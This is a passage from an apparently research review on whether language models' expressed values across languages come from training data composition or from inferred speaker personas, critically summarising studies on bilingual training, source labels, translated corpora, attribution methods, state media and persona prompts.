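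These differences are modest. Two English-only models disagreed by 2.26 on average after 1,500 steps and by 3.20 after 3,000, and the second language increased this by between 7 and 17 percent. The disagreement between English-only models also varied from pair to pair, with a standard deviation of 0.18 after 1,500 steps, which is about as large as the whole increase from the second language when the amount of English was equal. A simpler measure, which compares each concept's 25 nearest neighbours in the two models, rose only from 0.772 between English-only models to 0.787 between an English-only and a bilingual one.

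The case for a real effect therefore rests on its consistency. But the 32 results are not independent, since the same English-only models are the reference for several languages, and the researchers trained each bilingual condition with only one seed. With total training held equal, using different English documents also lowered the median excess from 0.53 to 0.32, which suggests noise, because different documents should, if anything, make two models differ more.

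Neither way of matching completely isolates the effect of the second language. When the amount of English is equal, the bilingual model has trained for twice as long, and disagreement between English-only models also grows with training. When total training is equal, the bilingual model has seen half as much English. Comparing two bilingual models, such as one with Persian and one with Dutch, would hold both quantities constant. Mukherjee and colleagues come close to this with twelve examples in which the same English concept moved towards opposite ends of a contrast depending on the second language. But with one seed per language, some of the 50,000 pairings of a concept with a contrast would reverse by chance.

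The alignment step should leave Dᵢ unchanged. A rotation preserves distances and angles, and each contrast is between two words in the same model, so the concept and the contrast rotate together. This would explain why the average excess was exactly 0.386 whichever set of vectors the researchers used to fit the rotation. If so, the agreement is not evidence that the result is robust, but it doesn't weaken the result either, because Dᵢ compares how words are arranged within each model, and that comparison needs no rotation.

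The most informative control is a list of 100 common physical words, including parts of the body. These words moved more than words for values, rituals and food, with an average excess of 0.483 against 0.386. They should have moved less if the second language brought mainly cultural associations, so the researchers conclude that the change in representations is general and not specifically cultural. Some of it could come from vocabulary alone. Ukrainian, for instance, commonly uses one word, *ruka*, for both "hand" and "arm", and a model that learns both languages may represent the two English words more similarly without learning anything about Ukrainian culture.

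Adding a language changes at least the linguistic form and the content of the training text. In this experiment it also changed the mix of text types, because the shares of books, subtitles and conversations in BabyBabelLM differ between languages. Mukherjee and colleagues list differences in word meaning and in which words occur together, and competition for the same parameters, as possible causes, but their controls cannot distinguish between these.

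The study also did not measure the models' output. Two models may give the same advice about caring for one's parents even if one places "duty" slightly closer to "collective" than the other does. And the study tested English concepts, so it does not address how the bilingual model answers questions in Persian.

The result is evidence against the idea that a model keeps what it learns from each language separate. If opinions cross between languages as these representations appear to, adding Arabic text to a corpus would shift a model's English answers as well as its Arabic ones, and the gap between the two would understate the effect of the Arabic text. AceGPT-Chat may be an example, since it matched Americans less closely than LLaMA-2-Chat did, even when the researchers prompted it in English.

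### News labelled with its source

On the persona account, language is a cue to who is writing. Researchers would find it hard to vary the language without changing the text, but they can easily add or remove a label naming a document's source. In *MAPLE* (2026), Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos used such labels to test whether a model can learn to choose between conflicting answers according to where a text comes from.

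Researchers trained models on English-language news from countries in Africa, America, Asia and Europe. In one version of the corpus, each article began with its web address, country and continent. The other version contained the same articles without these labels. Local models were trained on news from one continent, and global models on news from all four. Each model was trained on 41.9 billion tokens. The models had 500 million, 1 billion or 3 billion parameters, with only global models at the largest size.

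For the test, the researchers built a set of 1,700 questions whose answers depend on the country. For example, "Which agency releases census numbers?" has different answers in Sri Lanka and India. They asked each question under two country labels and counted a switch only if the model favoured the right local answer under both. A model that always gives the Indian answer would therefore never be counted as switching, even though it would be correct half the time.

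| Model | Labels only in the question | Labels in training and in the question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.04% | 7.78% |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.36% | 24.13% |

Training with labels raised the rate of switching by only 1.74 percentage points in the smaller model and 2.77 in the larger one, or about 30 and 47 of 1,700 questions. The researchers trained each model once, so they cannot say how much the rates would vary between training runs. Most of the switching occurred without any labels in training. A 3-billion-parameter model trained without labelled articles still switched on a fifth of the questions when the prompt named the country, presumably because it had learned from ordinary news what belongs to which country.

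The labels also helped the models predict text. Local models predicted news from their own continent better than news from elsewhere. A global model trained with labels predicted each continent's news better than one trained without them, and nearly as well as the local models. In effect, the labels helped one model keep text from different regions separate. The web address alone gave nearly the full benefit. About 43 percent of the addresses contain a country code, and an address can also identify the newspaper.

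Labels could not make up for missing text, however. When the researchers left out one continent's news, predictions for that continent got worse with or without labels. This result is relevant to languages with little text of their own, where, under the persona account, a model would draw on what outsiders have written about the speakers. But predicting the wording of African news is a different task from answering as a Kenyan would, and a model might be able to answer that way using knowledge from British newspapers.

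Models may also pick up information about an article's source when nobody supplies it. Mukherjee and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict an article's origin from a model's internal state. For a model that had never seen labels, the classifier used the state after the headline and identified the continent in 67.5 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent for guessing, and the country in 52 percent. Headlines often name places, so this doesn't show that the model had formed an idea of the writer. With web addresses, the figures rose to 91.5 and 89.5 percent, but the classifier then used the state just after the model had read the address, which often reveals the country.

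MAPLE shows something like the first half of the persona account in the earlier formula. A cue about the source changes the probabilities the model assigns to different answers, and training on text that carries the cue strengthens this effect. Every Arabic document is in effect labelled as Arabic, so a model could learn to use language as the same kind of cue. But the model might just as well associate "Sri Lanka" directly with the name of a government department, without inferring anything about a speaker.

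Question answering is also a poor proxy for values. Each question in the test has a correct answer once the country is known, and a model can give that answer, such as the name of the Sri Lankan census office, without endorsing any values. But if an assistant agrees that divorce is wrong because it was asked in Sinhala, it expresses that judgment as its own.

Mukherjee and colleagues did measure some opinions, but they compared only models that had labels in both training and the question with models that had them in neither. On survey questions that Durmus and colleagues collected, labels raised accuracy by 1.3 points for the smaller model and 8.4 for the larger. Part of that gain must come from the label in the question, which gives the country. However, adding labels to the prompts of about 18 existing small models that had not trained with them changed accuracy by between −2.1 and +0.4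 points. This hints that training with labels mattered for opinions too, but those models differ from the MAPLE ones in many other ways.

A second measure placed the models' WVS answers on a map of countries. With labels, the average distance to the requested country fell from 6.91 to 1.42 for the smaller model and from 5.79 to 2.61 for the larger. Yet the requested country was among the three nearest in only 3 of 15 cases. If the candidates were those same 15 countries, random guessing would also average 3. The labelled models' average position was near the centre of all the countries, so they may have moved from implausible answers to ordinary ones without learning much about any particular country.

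### A speaker written into the corpus

Minder and colleagues inserted first-person reflections into pretraining documents. Unlike a country label, which only identifies where a text comes from, these reflections show the model a speaker with definite values. Another model wrote them, following a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, dignity and power. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up only 0.55 percent of the training text.

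The researchers trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens. One model saw the reflections throughout pretraining, another saw them only in the final stage, and a third never saw them. All the models then had identical post-training, in which the assistant's answers expressed the same persona, so any remaining differences in values had to come from pretraining.

The researchers measured values with dilemmas that the training had not targeted. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and has to choose between reporting them and hiding them so that patients keep the drug. The researchers used many such choices to rank 16 values. Models that had seen reflections from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the others ranked learning and creativity highest. The model with early reflections also chose the risky option about 18 points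 less often than the model with none and 19 points less often than the one that saw them late.

Models with different pretraining thus remained clearly different after identical post-training. The researchers also varied the share of safety examples in post-training from 0 to 60 percent, which had little effect on how the models handled the dilemmas. Likewise, giving an assistant the same values in every language may not remove differences that pretraining left. In another test, Minder and colleagues removed every post-training example that cited particular articles of the constitution. The model that had seen reflections from the start still cited those articles at 21 percent of its usual rate, so it was using something it could only have learned in pretraining.

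None of this yet favours personas over text, because a reflection is also text with certain values in it. A smaller experiment, with 1.7-billion-parameter models, separates the two explanations somewhat better. When the reflections were in the third person, the model followed the constitution hardly better than one trained without reflections. The persona account can easily explain this, because a third-person commentary on honesty contains opinions but doesn't show a character who holds them and whom the assistant could later become. If a model only absorbed the opinions in its corpus, the grammatical person should matter much less.

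A more mundane explanation is that first-person reflections in pretraining gave the model practice at the kind of writing it learned in post-training, where the assistant's answers were also in the first person and contained similar reflections. Third-person reflections did not give it this practice. Minder and colleagues found that a match between the two stages was essential for the improvement on the dilemmas. They call this match persona binding, but a model that had only learned a style of writing might need it too.

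The researchers took their general user prompts from English conversations, and none of the main experiments tests whether the persona keeps its values in another language. To test this with the same method, an experimenter could train a model on English and Arabic text, insert the reflections only into the English documents, post-train the model in English and then present the dilemmas in Arabic. If the persona account is right, the values should appear in Arabic too, provided the model treats the Arabic-speaking assistant as the same character, whereas on the data-composition account they should appear mainly in English. Values could also carry over because knowledge in general transfers between the two languages, so the experimenter would need a comparison, such as testing whether facts inserted only into the English text also carry over.

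The 1.7-billion-parameter models, trained on 100 billion tokens, ranked the 16 values similarly and chose the risky option about equally often whether or not they had seen reflections. The differences on the dilemmas appeared only in the larger models with more training. A null result from a model the size of those in *Double Trouble* would therefore be weak evidence about values in the assistants that people use.

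### Separating the language from the content

In all of these experiments, either the language and content of the text change together or the language stays the same. Varying them independently requires four bodies of text, for example: native Indonesian writing, native Tamil writing, and the same English writing translated into each language. The two translations have the same content in different languages, and comparing native with translated Indonesian varies the content within one language.

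The experimenter would start with one model already trained on English and a moderate amount of native Indonesian and Tamil, so that it had some chance to learn who writes in each language. The experimenter would then train four copies, each on one of the four corpora, and ask each copy the same value questions in its new training language.

Suppose that 65 percent of the relevant native Indonesian passages agree with a statement, as do 50 percent of the Tamil ones and 35 percent of the English ones. If the new text outweighs the model's earlier training data, the two accounts predict roughly the following levels of agreement.

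| Text added | Asked in Indonesian | Asked in Tamil |
|---|---|---|
| Native writing | Both accounts: 65% | Both accounts: 50% |
| Translated English | Data-composition account: 35%. Persona account: between 35% and 65% | Data-composition account: 35%. Persona account: between 35% and 50% |

Both accounts predict a 15-point gap between the languages after training on native text. After training on translated text, the data-composition account predicts no gap, while the persona account predicts that part of it will remain. Researchers can compare the accounts by dividing the gap after training on translations by the gap after training on native text. A ratio of 0 favours the data-composition account and a ratio of 1 favours the persona account, as long as the answers from each copy of the model move towards the views of the people who speak its language.

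The persona account predicts a range of outcomes because the translations also teach the model about speakers. A model trained on a million Indonesian pages that appear to be written by Americans may learn that people who write in Indonesian think like Americans. With enough translated text, both accounts therefore predict no gap. If there is too little, the data-composition account predicts that a gap will remain, because the native text from the first stage of training still affects the model.

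To distinguish the two accounts, the experimenter could remove every passage about one topic, such as robots that care for the elderly, from the native text in the first stage. The translated text would then contain the only opinions on these robots in the model's training data, so the data-composition account would predict the same answer in both languages even after a small amount of translated text. The persona account would still predict a gap. The experimenter could also ask the model in English what typical Indonesian and Tamil writers believe. If it still describes them differently but gives identical answers in both languages, that would be good evidence against the persona account.

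Machine translation adds a difficulty because translated text tends to follow the phrasing of the original. A model could learn to associate stilted Indonesian with Americans and fluent Indonesian with Indonesians. Researchers could test for this by asking each question in both styles. If the stilted wording produced more American answers, the model would be using style as evidence about the source, much as the MAPLE models used web addresses.

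Researchers could also train a model on Indonesian text translated into English and see whether its English answers express more Indonesian values. Both accounts predict that they would, because the translations change both the opinions in the English text and the people who appear to write in English.

### Models trained on translated text

Much of the material for this design already exists, because developers use translated text to make up for shortages in most languages. *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* (2025) reports that a model trained from scratch on such translations can on average match or beat Llama 3.2 and Gemma on nine non-English tests of understanding and reasoning.

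A model can evidently learn much of a language from translations alone, but less about the people who speak it. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which presents a large collection of text translated into 36 languages, compares four models that differ only in their Norwegian pretraining text. Two were trained on text written in Norwegian, and two on English text translated into Norwegian by different programs. The models trained on native text did better throughout training on Norwegian idioms and on a quiz about Norwegian culture, while those trained on translations eventually did better on Norwegian versions of two common-sense and science tests. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026), a study of small models trained on text translated into English, gives the likely reason for the gap on culture, which is that a translated corpus keeps the content of its source documents.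 This result is consistent with both accounts, because even a model that adopts a Norwegian persona can't answer quiz questions about Norwegian television if it has never read about it.

Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, trained models of 124 to 774 million parameters on all four kinds of text in the design above: native Indonesian, native Tamil, and English translated into each. On sentiment analysis and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, the models trained on translations performed nearly as well as those trained on native text, or better.

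Detecting abusive language, which the researchers tested only in Indonesian, was different. The table gives accuracy, averaged over the categories, after they trained every model for the task on the same translated examples.

| Model size | No pretraining | Translated English | Translated English, then native text | Native text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 41.3 | 42.5 | 47.6 | 52.6 |
| 355 million | 41.8 | 44.1 | 49.5 | 53.0 |
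| 774 million | 41.0 | 45.2 | 48.3 | 54.7 |

This task is the closest any of these studies comes to a value judgment, since people in different cultures disagree about what counts as abuse. Velasco and Roque attribute the difference to cultural nuance. But the models trained on translations did only slightly better than models with no pretraining, which suggests that the translated text may simply have lacked many of the words Indonesians use to insult one another. The native Indonesian corpus was also about 50% larger than the translated one, though its size did not help on the other tasks.

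Velasco and Roque's models would need several changes before they could be used to test the two accounts. They trained a separate model from scratch for each corpus, so neither account predicts a gap between the models trained only on translations. Their translation program also scored 38.7 for Indonesian but 4.6 for Tamil on a standard 0-to-100 measure of overlap with human translations, so a difference between the two languages could come from garbled Tamil.

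None of these studies measured the values the models express, and apparently no published study has done so for models pretrained on translated text. Such a study would require considerable but not prohibitive computing. A single pretraining run for one of Minder and colleagues' larger models took about 40 hours on 160 processors. Fine-tuning an existing model on parallel texts takes far less computing, but the experimenter cannot control what the model had already learned about the speakers of each language.

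## Can a shift in values be traced to the content of particular training texts?

Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024), in *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, fine-tuned a small multilingual model on the same sentences in several languages and measured how its answers to value questions changed. They then tried to identify the sentences that had caused the changes. If a model gives more religious answers after training on the Bible in Korean, the cause may be what the verses say about faith, but it may also be their vocabulary, their grammar or the additional training itself.

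### The same sentences in four languages

The model was Google's mT5, which fills gaps in text and is not an assistant. Most of the analysis concerns its smallest version, with 300 million parameters. Earlier researchers had turned World Values Survey (WVS) questions into 237 sentences with a gap, such as "It is ___ to do interesting work", which professionals translated into 13 languages. Each sentence had two options, in this example "important" and "unimportant", and the one to which the model assigned the higher probability counted as its answer.

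Choenni and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of mT5 in Farsi, Korean, Hindi or Russian, using human translations of the same sentences from Wikipedia, the Bible or the Quran. They also fine-tuned copies on English news from the New Yorker, Reuters and Fox News, to represent the left, centre and right. They then tested every copy on the questions in all 13 languages.

Training a copy of a model on 2,000 sentences of news or Wikipedia text changed between 7 and 35 percent of its answers, depending on the text and the two languages involved. For religious text, the range was 9 to 43 percent. Among the news sources, Reuters tended to change the most answers, which is hard to explain by political slant. The language of the question mattered more than the text. Answers in Farsi, for example, changed more than those in other languages, whichever text the copy was trained on.

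Fine-tuning in each of the four languages changed mostly the same answers. On average, only 14 percent of the changes were unique to one language. If each copy of the model had changed a random quarter of its answers, at least 42 percent would have been unique. The overlap most likely arose because some answers were nearly tied to begin with. If a model gives "important" a probability of 51 percent and "unimportant" 49, almost any further training can reverse the order. The main results do not include a comparison with copies that differ only in their random seed, so they do not show how many answers would have changed anyway.

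Choenni and colleagues also compared the direction of the changes, using the probabilities behind all the answers. The direction, too, depended mostly on the language of the question, with some exceptions. In many languages, training on the Farsi Bible moved answers differently than training on the other three translations did. The Bible and the Quran also had the least similar effects on questions about religion, which suggests that the texts' content mattered there.

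Copies of mT5 trained on the same content in different languages mostly shifted in the same way, as the data-composition account predicts. But this is only weak evidence against the persona account, because mT5 had probably learned too little about the speakers of each language to imitate them. Before fine-tuning, its answers correlated poorly with survey answers from the countries where people speak each language. On average, training on either religious text moved its German answers closer to those of Germans, but moved its Urdu, Serbian and Vietnamese answers further from those of people in Pakistan, Serbia and Vietnam.

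### How attribution works

Training-data attribution estimates how a particular output would have changed if a particular example had been missing from the training data. Retraining the model without each example in turn would measure this directly, but would take far too many training runs. Researchers can instead train models on many random subsets of the data and calculate from the results how much each example contributes, though this may still take tens of thousands of runs.

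Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, found a way to estimate these contributions with far fewer models, in five steps:

1. Treat the trained model as if small changes to its parameters had proportional effects on its output. The estimate then needs only gradients, which list how much an output would change if each parameter rose slightly.
2. Compress each gradient from millions of numbers to a few thousand with a random projection, which roughly preserves how similar the gradients are to one another.
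3. Score every training example with a formula borrowed from logistic regression, a simple statistical model for which attribution is well understood.
4. Average over several models trained on random subsets of the data, to reduce the effects of chance.
5. Set small scores to zero, because a prediction usually depends on only a few examples.

For a single model, the score of training example i for a prediction z is

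τᵢ = φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ (1 − pᵢ),

where φ(z) and φᵢ are the compressed gradients of the prediction and the example, Φ contains the gradients of all the training examples, and pᵢ is the probability the model gives to the example's correct answer. An example scores highly if fitting it also makes the prediction more likely, and if the model does not already predict the example well.

The formula has no term for meaning. Two sentences can have similar gradients because they express the same opinion, or because they share a rare word or a grammatical pattern. For example, a sentence about how important the harvest is to a village might make mT5 more likely to put "important" in the gap about interesting work, even though the sentence isn't about work.

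Park and colleagues saw something like this with facts. They fine-tuned the small version of mT5 on short texts, then removed some of the texts and retrained it. Accuracy on the related questions fell by 34 percent when they removed the texts that TRAK had picked as most influential, but by only 12 percent when they removed the texts listed as stating the facts. One explanation they offer is that the model learned from sentence structure. For example, it could learn to call a person from Korea "Korean" from a text that calls a person from Bulgaria "Bulgarian". The texts TRAK picked did affect the answers, but mostly not by stating the fact in question.

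### Different sentences behind the same shift

Choenni and colleagues used TRAK to find the 100 training sentences that most influenced each changed answer. When different fine-tuning languages produced the same change, fewer than 5 percent of these sentences were translations of one another. That is close to chance for the smaller training sets, since two random lists of 100 from the same 2,000 sentences would share five on average. If the meaning of particular verses had caused the change, the same verses should have been influential in both Korean and Russian, for example.

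The lists of influential sentences overlapped much more within one fine-tuning language. When training on the Bible in Russian changed answers in several test languages, 62 percent of the influential sentences were the same across those languages. The figure was 49 percent for Korean and up to 20 percent for Farsi and Hindi. Choenni and colleagues conclude that the semantic content of the training text might not be the main reason for the shifts.

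The low overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because the measure compares individual sentences. The Bible has many verses about prayer. If one of them was influential in Korean and another in Russian, the measure would count them as different even though they convey the same attitude. The formula also gives higher scores to sentences that the model predicts badly, and a verse that is hard to predict in Korean may be easy in Russian. A better test would remove every verse on a topic from both translations, retrain the model, and check whether the same answers change back.

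Another experiment suggests that both language and content affect how influential a training sentence is. Choenni and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the model on all four languages together, using translations of the same 2,500 sentences in each. For the Bible, Russian and Farsi sentences were the most influential on average, and this result held with a second random seed. For the Quran, the most influential were Russian and Korean sentences. Content alone cannot explain why some languages had more influence, because the sentences had the same content in all four. But the ranking differed between the two books, so the researchers infer that content plays some part.

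These results reveal little about how a model acquires values in pretraining, where it may encounter an opinion in thousands of documents with different wording. That variety makes it easier for the model to learn the opinion separately from the grammar of any one sentence. Fine-tuning on 2,000 sentences can change a model's existing answers without giving it enough evidence to learn a new attitude.

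### Searching an open corpus

Calculating gradients for every document in a pretraining corpus would take a great deal of computation. If the developer has published the corpus, searching it for text that could explain an output takes less. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) did this in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, using a method they called MEMOED. They studied OLMo-7B, an open model whose training corpus, Dolma, is public.

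They had the model complete sentences such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat". For each of 110 cultures, they collected 300 completions about food and 300 about clothing. If the model named miso soup, they looked for documents that mentioned both miso soup and Japan. A document counted as support if the two terms were close enough to fall within one training passage and it mentioned Japan at least as often as all other cultures combined. Documents that mentioned other cultures somewhat more often also counted if Japan and miso soup were at most two sentences apart.

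The contribution score is the number of supporting documents divided by the number that mention the item. Li and colleagues classified the item as memorised for Japan if Japan's score was at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average across all the cultures for which the model named it. They used a simpler rule for items that the model named for five or fewer cultures. They also counted an item as generic if the model named it for at least half of the 110 cultures.

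| | Food | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised items, as a share of all different items | 46% | 26% |
| Memorised items, as a share of responses | 4.1% | 0.8% |
| Generic items, as a share of responses | 79.2% | 91.1% |

The model could name many specific dishes, but it named each of them rarely and repeatedly named generic items like chicken and T-shirts. Almost every generic item of clothing appeared in Dolma at least 1,000 times as often as the memorised ones. Cultures that appeared in more documents had more memorised items, with a correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. For less common cultures, the model often named items from better-known ones.

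The method probably misses some memorised items. No number in a set of n can be more than √(n − 1) standard deviations above the set's average, so an item that the model named for six or seven cultures cannot reach the threshold of 2.6. Even a strong association in the corpus doesn't prove that the documents containing it caused the output, because Li and colleagues did not retrain the model without them.

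Food and clothing are also much easier to trace than values. A researcher can search a corpus for "miso soup", but people can express the belief that children should obey their parents in countless ways, often without stating it. The prompts were in English and named the culture, so they did not test the effect of changing the language. If opinions follow the same pattern as food, a model trained on little text in a language would tend to express opinions that are common in the whole corpus, which would fit the data-composition account.

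### Common names that models fail to recognise

More training text about a culture does not always help a model handle that culture. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (Naous and Xu, 2025) compares how models handle Arab and Western names in Arabic and English. The researchers collected 58,086 names of people, places, dishes and other things, and inserted them into Arabic sentences and their English translations. One task was to find the name in a passage. Another tested which of two names a model rated as more likely in a sentence that only an Arab name would suit.

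In Arabic, Llama-3.3-70B correctly identified Arab places 80.7 percent of the time and Western ones 95.6 percent. In English, the figures were 98.6 and 99.9 percent. Several models also favoured unsuitable Western names more strongly in Arabic than in English for nearly every type of name. Neither the training-data account nor the persona account predicts this, because both imply that an Arabic prompt should make the Arab option more likely.

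Ambiguous words explain much of the difference. The Arabic name of the dish makloube also means "flipped", while "lasagna" refers only to food. Models did worst on Arab names that appeared more than a million times in a large collection of Arabic web text, many of which were also ordinary words. They also had trouble with names that look like common words in Farsi, Urdu or other languages written in Arabic script. Tokenizers add to the problem because once a word is frequent enough to become a single token, the model receives the same token for all its meanings.

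Naous and Xu studied names rather than values, and they searched web text as a stand-in for the models' unpublished training data. But their results show that a model can appear to prefer Western culture because it fails to recognise an Arabic word, and that researchers cannot predict a model's behaviour just by counting how often a culture appears in its corpus.

### Political opinions and state media

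The best evidence that the content of particular texts shifts a model's judgments comes from politics. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models, for documents that shared long passages with Chinese newspaper articles published from government scripts or with news from an official app that teaches the ideas of Xi Jinping. They found 3.1 million, or 1.64 percent of the total, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so excluding those sites would leave most of the material in the training data.

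The researchers then further pretrained copies of Llama 2, a model with 13 billion parameters and little Chinese training data, each on one of three collections of Chinese text. AceGPT's developers had added Arabic text in general, but these researchers varied the content of the added text. One collection was scripted news, another was unscripted news from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, and the third was a random sample of other Chinese web pages. They then gave every copy the same post-training in English.

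After training on only 6,400 scripted news articles, the model gave answers to questions in Chinese about China that were more favourable to its government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. Training on unscripted news or web pages also made answers more favourable, but less so. Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on web pages answered yes. The copy trained on unscripted news described a hybrid system, and the copy trained on scripted news called China a democracy.

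The comparison between the two kinds of news is especially informative because it holds language, topic and date constant, but it does not show whether the opinions themselves or the way the articles express them had the larger effect. Waight and colleagues suggest that the consistent phrasing of official messages makes them easier for a model to learn.

Both accounts predict this shift, since a model trained on party newspapers could repeat their claims or answer as one of their writers would. The effect on other languages better distinguishes them. After training on scripted news, answers also became more favourable to the Chinese government in traditional Chinese, Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, which share progressively fewer tokens with the simplified Chinese training text. There is no obvious reason why an implied Japanese speaker should admire that government more than an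 implied Russian speaker would. This favours the data-composition account, because the pattern follows shared writing rather than speakers' likely views. Training might instead have changed the Assistant's character in general, with the change carrying over best to similar scripts. In that case, though, the language of the question would not be what selects the persona.

Commercial models show a similar difference between languages. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, and judged the Chinese answers more favourable to China's government 75.3 percent of the time. For questions that were not about China, the figure was about 50 percent. The researchers also tested models on 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of its language's speakers. Where the press was less free, answers in the local language tended to be more favourable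 to the government, compared with answers in English. Good Authority, a political science website, reports the same pattern for the newer GPT-5.5 in 38 countries. These comparisons are correlational, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways besides their media.

State media may matter even more in languages with little other text. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), state media supplies up to 17.8 percent of web data in some of these languages, with the highest share in Uyghur. Censorship can also change a corpus by removing opposing views. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which presents a multilingual model, argues that Russian web text on LGBT rights over-represents the state's position because the law suppresses other views. The developers therefore filtered their Russian data by topic.

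The WVS measures personal values rather than favourability towards a government, but this kind of filtering could connect the two. A developer could train one model on the filtered Russian text and another on the unfiltered text, then ask both in Russian about homosexuality and about topics the filter doesn't cover, such as divorce, to see how far any change spreads beyond the filtered topic.

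## Does a prompt in a language act like an instruction to answer as its speaker?

If a question in Korean makes a model answer as a Korean speaker would, an English prompt telling the model that it is a Korean speaker should change its answers in a similar way. Testing this requires no access to the training data. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* ran the test with 600 requests for advice and 12 languages besides English. The two kinds of prompt produced clearly different advice, but the advice had more in common than the paper's title suggests.

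### Advice in Korean and advice from "a native Korean speaker"

The questions came from a public forum about interpersonal problems, with 150 each on work, friends, relationships and family. One was how to stop a father-in-law from entering the house unannounced. The researchers machine-translated the questions and put them to eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and several of Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 models.

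In the native-language condition, a model received the question in a language such as Korean and answered in that language. The answer was then translated into English using a second prompt. In the persona condition, the model received the original English question after the sentence "You are a native Korean speaker" and answered in English. For the baseline, it answered the English question without a persona.

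In a separate task, the models had to choose whether to confront (raise the problem directly with the other person or someone in authority), disengage (withdraw or wait) or redirect (take a less direct route, such as finding a mediator). This task comes closest to a value judgment, since it often involves choosing between frankness and keeping the peace.

Averaged over all models and languages, the models chose confrontation for 34.1 percent of questions in plain English, 32.3 percent with the persona and 28.8 percent in the native-language condition. Redirection rose from 52.0 percent in plain English to 53.4 percent with the persona and 57.6 percent in the native-language condition. The persona therefore reduced confrontation about a third as much as the native language did. The paper describes the persona as favouring confrontation, but this is true only relative to the native-language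 answers.

The two prompts also ranked the languages alike. The table gives the percentage of choices that were confrontation.

| Languages | Question in the language | English question, "native speaker" |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 23.0 | 28.0 |
| Arabic, Persian, Turkish | 27.5 | 31.5 |
| Spanish, Italian, Portuguese | 30.7 | 33.4 |
| German, Dutch, Swedish | 34.1 | 37.0 |

The persona results predict which languages reduce confrontation most, but they underestimate the reduction. Part of the gap may come from giving the model any persona at all. The researchers did not include "You are a native English speaker" as a control. If that sentence alone raised confrontation by three points, the effects of persona and language would match almost exactly for the two European groups and differ by one or two points for the others.

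The open-ended answers seem to show a different effect, rather than a weaker version of the same one. GPT-4o scored each answer for style and for how much practical guidance it gave, such as a plan or a warning about consequences. Compared with the English baseline, practical guidance fell by 0.54 standard deviations in the native-language answers and by 0.98 in the persona answers. Attention to other people's feelings fell by 0.38 and 0.59, respectively, although the persona answers contained more words with a positive tone.

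In one example, a user complains that her boyfriend answers all criticism with "I didn't mean to". GPT-5.5's Korean answer suggests telling him that the criticism isn't an attack and is meant to improve the relationship. Its answer as a native Korean speaker tells him to take responsibility and stop defending himself.

### What a mismatch rules out

These results show that asking a question in Korean doesn't affect the models' answers in the same way as telling them "You are a native Korean speaker". An explicit persona of this kind therefore can't explain the language effect, and researchers can't use it as a substitute for asking in Korean.

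But the persona account can hold even if the two are not equivalent, since the model may infer a different speaker from the one the instruction describes. The persona condition describes a Korean speaker who replies in English, perhaps someone who has lived abroad, while a question written in Korean suggests a person who lives in Korea. The researchers also tried describing the speaker as someone "who grew up using that language" or "who currently uses that language". In a smaller test with 100 questions and two models, both wordings still led to more confrontation than the native-language condition, but they also described someone who answers in English.

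Comparing the two prompts question by question would be more informative than comparing averages. Suppose that asking in Korean changes a model's choice on 60 of the 600 questions, while the persona changes it on 20. If the two effects were unrelated, about two questions would change under both prompts. If 15 did, the persona would seem to have a weaker version of the same effect as the language.

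Experimenters could also try many descriptions, varying the person's age, education, home town and reason for writing, and look for one that reproduces the Korean answers. With enough descriptions, one will fit by luck, so they would have to choose the best one using half of the questions and test it on the other half. If no description came close, that would be strong evidence against the persona account, while the failure of a single description would be only weak evidence.

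The effect of the persona also varied greatly between models. In the control, models answered in English after the question had been translated into the other language and back. Claude Opus 4.6 chose confrontation for 38.4 percent of questions in the control, 30.4 percent with the persona and 19.3 percent in the native-language condition. For the smallest Gemma model, the persona and the language lowered the rate by nearly the same amount (24.1, 18.0 and 18.7 percent, in the same order). For GPT-5.5, the persona raised the rate slightly, while the language lowered it (35.2, 36.8 and 29.4 percent). So whether a "native speaker" persona has a similar effect to the language depends on the model as well as on how the persona is described.

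### What translation could explain

The judge read the native-language answers in translation but the persona answers as originally written. Translation can make a text blander or more formal, and that change could be mistaken for an effect of Korean. The control just described helps separate these effects, as does a second condition in which the model read the question in the foreign language but answered in English.

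| Condition | Confrontation | Attention to feelings | Practical guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question translated and back, answer in English | 35.4% | −0.07 | −0.09 |
| Question in the language, answer in English | 30.1% | −0.12 | −0.32 |
| Question and answer in the language | 28.8% | −0.38 | −0.54 |
| English question, "native speaker" | 32.3% | −0.59 | −0.98 |

Translation back into English can't explain the choice of action, because the models picked from the same three English labels in every condition. Poor translation of the questions doesn't seem to explain it either. Confrontation was slightly more common when the questions had been translated out of English and back than when they were in the original English. This round trip can hide mistakes, since a model may turn a clumsy Korean sentence back into good English, but the researchers also repeated their analysis with only the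 4,015 best of the 7,200 translated questions. The difference in confrontation between the persona and native-language conditions kept the same direction in every language.

On style, however, asking the question in another language had little effect on the model's attention to feelings as long as it answered in English. Most of the decline appeared only when the model answered in the other language and its answer was then translated. Korean advice may really be more reserved, or the translation may have removed some warmth. Translating the English answers into Korean and back would show how much translation alone removes, but the paper doesn't include this test.

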